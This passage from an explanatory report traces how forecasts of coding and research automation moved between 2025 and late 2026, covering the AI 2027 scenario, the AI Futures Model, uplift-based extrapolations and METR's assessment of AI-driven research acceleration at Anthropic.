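AI: a₀ + a·t

The AI starts ahead, because a₀ is larger than h₀, but gains less from each further hour, because a is smaller than h. The AI's time horizon is the point where the human catches up, t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a). As a approaches h, the horizon goes to infinity, even though the AI's abilities remain finite. If the difference between h and a shrinks by the same amount each year, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the one before.

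The physicist replied that returns to extra time diminish and eventually hit a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines oversimplify, but said curved ones gave the same qualitative result. He also accepted that it would be reasonable to assume exponential growth and a lower threshold for automated coding instead.

His model shows that an infinite horizon is coherent, but not when growth starts to accelerate, which the forecast depends on. The AI Futures Project itself said growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until just before the end.

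The second reason is the older argument that long projects draw on the same few skills, whatever their length. Lifland tried to quantify this without looking at how his numbers would change the forecast. He judged that each doubling of task length should need about 93% as much progress as the last between hours and weeks, and 70% between weeks and years. His estimates imply that the April curve accelerated too early and that most of the acceleration belongs at horizons nobody has measured.

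titotal pointed out how strange the far end of the curve is. With the central values, AI goes from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, even without AI-assisted research. Computing power and training data hardly change in that time, so general skill would have to account for almost all of it.

The new model sets this parameter at 92%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing it can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's two reasons make eventual acceleration plausible, but neither fixes its timing to within a decade. The measurements made in 2025 did not narrow the timing much. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August implied a doubling time of about seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a return to the long-run trend.

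### The most likely year and the median

In November 2025 a dispute arose over what the year in the scenario's title meant. Critics observed that none of the authors had given even odds to a superhuman coder by 2027. On 22 November the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal, or most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. In Lifland's revised Method 1, 2027 is the most likely single year, the median is February 2029, and a tenth of the simulations finish after 2052. The possibility of a delay lasting decades moves the median later but doesn't change the most likely year.

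Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing started, but that the median had slipped by the time of publication. It was then 2028 for a superhuman coder. Changing the dates would have meant redoing much of more than a year's work, and Lifland thought 2027 was about as defensible as 2028. The April forecast did publish medians later than the scenario's dates, so the authors did not invent the distinction between the two afterwards, but readers were always likely to remember the year in the title.

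### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December the team replaced both methods with a single model. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, it has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extends METR's trend, but lets it bend down if growth in computing power or staff slows, and bend up as AI helps with research or as doublings get easier.
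2. **Automating research taste.** This ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long it takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and on how far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. Progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and otherwise it fizzles until more computing power arrives. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, falls in this stage, as does superintelligence.

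The AC replaces the superhuman coder (SC) as the first milestone and drops the SC's requirements for speed and number of agents. Even so, Lifland set the time horizon needed for an AC at about 125 years, compared with the 10 work-years he had required for an SC.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a median of late 2030 for the AC. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. He gives a 10% chance that the AC arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April and was glad he had.

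Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later, mostly by deferring to the model over his intuition. He still gave some weight to his sense that the AC would arrive within five years, by the end of 2030. The limitations he took most seriously were that AIs do not keep learning on the job and that they need far more data than people do.

According to the AI Futures Project, the new model predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the difference comes from expecting less acceleration of research before coding is fully automated. The team changed its views more because of better modelling than because of new evidence.

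Press reports in January 2026 presented this as news that the forecast for "AGI", a loose term for AI with general human-level ability, had moved to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published that month, listed substantial errors in the coverage. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new result based on median inputs, which exaggerated the delay. They had also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's inputs. The team accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

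The milestones need separate comparisons:

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, in the scenario | March 2027 | No new scenario |
| Superhuman coder, model median | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 |
| Superhuman coder, final medians | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | Replaced by the AC |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | Not yet defined | Model late 2030, final forecast mid-2032 |
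| Superintelligence, Lifland | About nine months after the SC in the scenario | 30% within one year of the AC, 60% within three |

Lifland's date of around 2034 is for superintelligence, which he expects some time after coding is automated. His final forecast for coding had moved from 2030 to mid-2032, though those two dates are for different milestones. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the new model that events would probably happen a few years later than in the scenario. He guessed that AI able to keep learning on the job, which he expected shortly before AGI, might arrive by January 2029 or 2030.

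## How agents and forecasts changed in 2026

### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 made dated predictions about 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the quantities they could measure at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging across categories gave figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging across individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought these were a worse guide.

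| Quantity | Scenario or model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed | 1.04 times that pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI help | Growing through 2025 | End of 2025 about where the scenario had started |

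The coding score had started at 72%, so the best models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Time horizons look much closer to the prediction, though they grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that most readers had seen.

AI 2027's description of stumbling agents held up well. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people adopted the agent. Meanwhile, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September.

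The speed-up of research, or uplift, was the weakest result, and it matters most to the argument that agents will help build their successors. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of what AI contributed in early 2025, which left their estimate for the end of the year at 17% of the predicted level. A critic objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. Kokotajlo replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. Revenue suggests that customers find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much agents speed up research.

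By August the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75%, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. The three conceded that the scenario was wrong to have the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power in mid-2026, because they thought they would have heard if that had happened. The prediction that Chinese models would trail by about six months was more accurate, since the gap was about four months in one benchmark comparison.

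### The April update

Forecasters changed their predictions in the spring because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

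Cotra treated the 12 hours as a rough figure. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. The test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough to tell the best models apart.

The April forecasts still relied on it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required for an AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

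Other evidence pointed the same way. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after release. The team also gave a little weight to the views of some company researchers it respected, who still predicted automated AI research sooner than the team did.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their new co-author Brendan Halstead wanted a different yardstick. Nobody could say what time horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite one would do, and the old dispute about superexponential growth still moved the date by years. They turned to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI help. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extrapolated was uplift minus 1:

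u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/T)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and T is the doubling time. Solving for the time at which uplift reaches the level of an AC gives:

t = T · log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. So uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that ends in May 2028. The answer is easy to vary:

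| Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Uplift at the AC | Months to the AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast far less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift is a bigger concern. METR's experiments with software developers had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR believed those results were too low because the developers who valued AI most were refusing to join a study that sometimes made them work without it.

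The doubling time came largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. METR (2026) had concluded in May that one such survey was of little use as evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Lifland and colleagues accepted that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that the trend would still be fast unless the overestimate was also growing.

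They also fitted a curve to revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself, and the team admitted that a subconscious wish to confirm existing views might have influenced the choices.

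In the full model, each doubling can take less time as AI speeds up research, so the model can give earlier dates than the simple formula. The three authors' final median dates for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 and January 2030. All three were now conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later the team discarded these forecasts, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The report was an attempt to find out from inside a company how much AI was speeding up AI research.

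METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

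Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had been rising by about 15 points a year and then began rising by about 29, according to a chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's main estimate was that the rate had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the noise in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted about equally well. When models from all developers were included, the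 estimate was 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger than it was.

The unreleased models strengthen the case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought these internal models ruled out the explanation that a single model, Claude Mythos, had produced a one-off jump. One could still argue for that explanation from public releases alone. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.

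METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, but now tried many more ideas.

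In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. With an uplift of 12, the August formula would leave less than one doubling before the AC. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about 2 times faster. Some of that difference is expected, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait days for computing power.

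Outsiders cannot check much of this and must rely on METR's account. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect details that could help its competitors speed up. METR was allowed to disclose where its findings depended on redacted material. The public evidence supports an acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

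Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just under 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

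That threshold is roughly progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the public report to judge that Anthropic had crossed it. In a securities filing that Cotra quoted on 6 November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

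### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project published its response the same day. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic on METR's numbers gives about the same:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

They estimated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though it had previously been the quantity that lagged furthest behind. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that high by November.

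Speeding up software progress 1.7-fold also requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour must become about 2.6 times as productive for software progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. With a SAR, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028. They want AI companies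 to pause or slow down because they think nobody is on track to give a SAR the goals its developers intend.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
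| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Self-reported labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods draw on the same company's data, and several rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date is the least trustworthy because it comes from the small fraction of runs that matched an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability, and the authors were still unsure why the model had been wrong. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. However, some of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from AI, and including it would make their dates earlier.

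The share credited to AI is also open to dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He calculated that counting the growth in computing power separately brings AI's share below 50%. By the same arithmetic as before, the speed-up due to AI would then be under 1.45. The correction is fair, although by this account AI's help was also the reason to buy the extra computing power.

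In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the report as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, since AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thought it was only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. More AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which refutes the strongest claims about such bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson had always found that version of the claim more plausible.

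### Work that is hard to check

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, as does much of the other encouraging evidence about agents. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs can often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to verify. Its author thought the horizon at high reliability, such as 90%, was much lower. An agent that can run a test suite for hours can recover from many mistakes, but someone who asks it for a research strategy has no such test to give it.

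The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, the ECI. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

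These are failures of research taste, the skill that separates an AC from a SAR. They also resemble the weakness FutureSearch pointed out in April 2025, when it distinguished jobs with ready-made tests from jobs with a vague brief. The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is a reason for caution about any forecast that extrapolates such scores, including the November update, which relied on the ECI trend.

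Some evidence points the other way. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But that study also used verifiable tasks, so it cannot show whether the skill carries over to work without a clear answer.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability.

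If the chasm is growing, it is the best reason to doubt a SAR in 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt the stages before it. Although people at Anthropic still decide which experiments are worth running, METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast. AI 2027 describes much the same arrangement with Agent-1, which speeds up research while people manage it closely. Agents still fail, but the standard is higher than it was for the burrito orders of 2025. Epoch's test measured them against a professional researcher.
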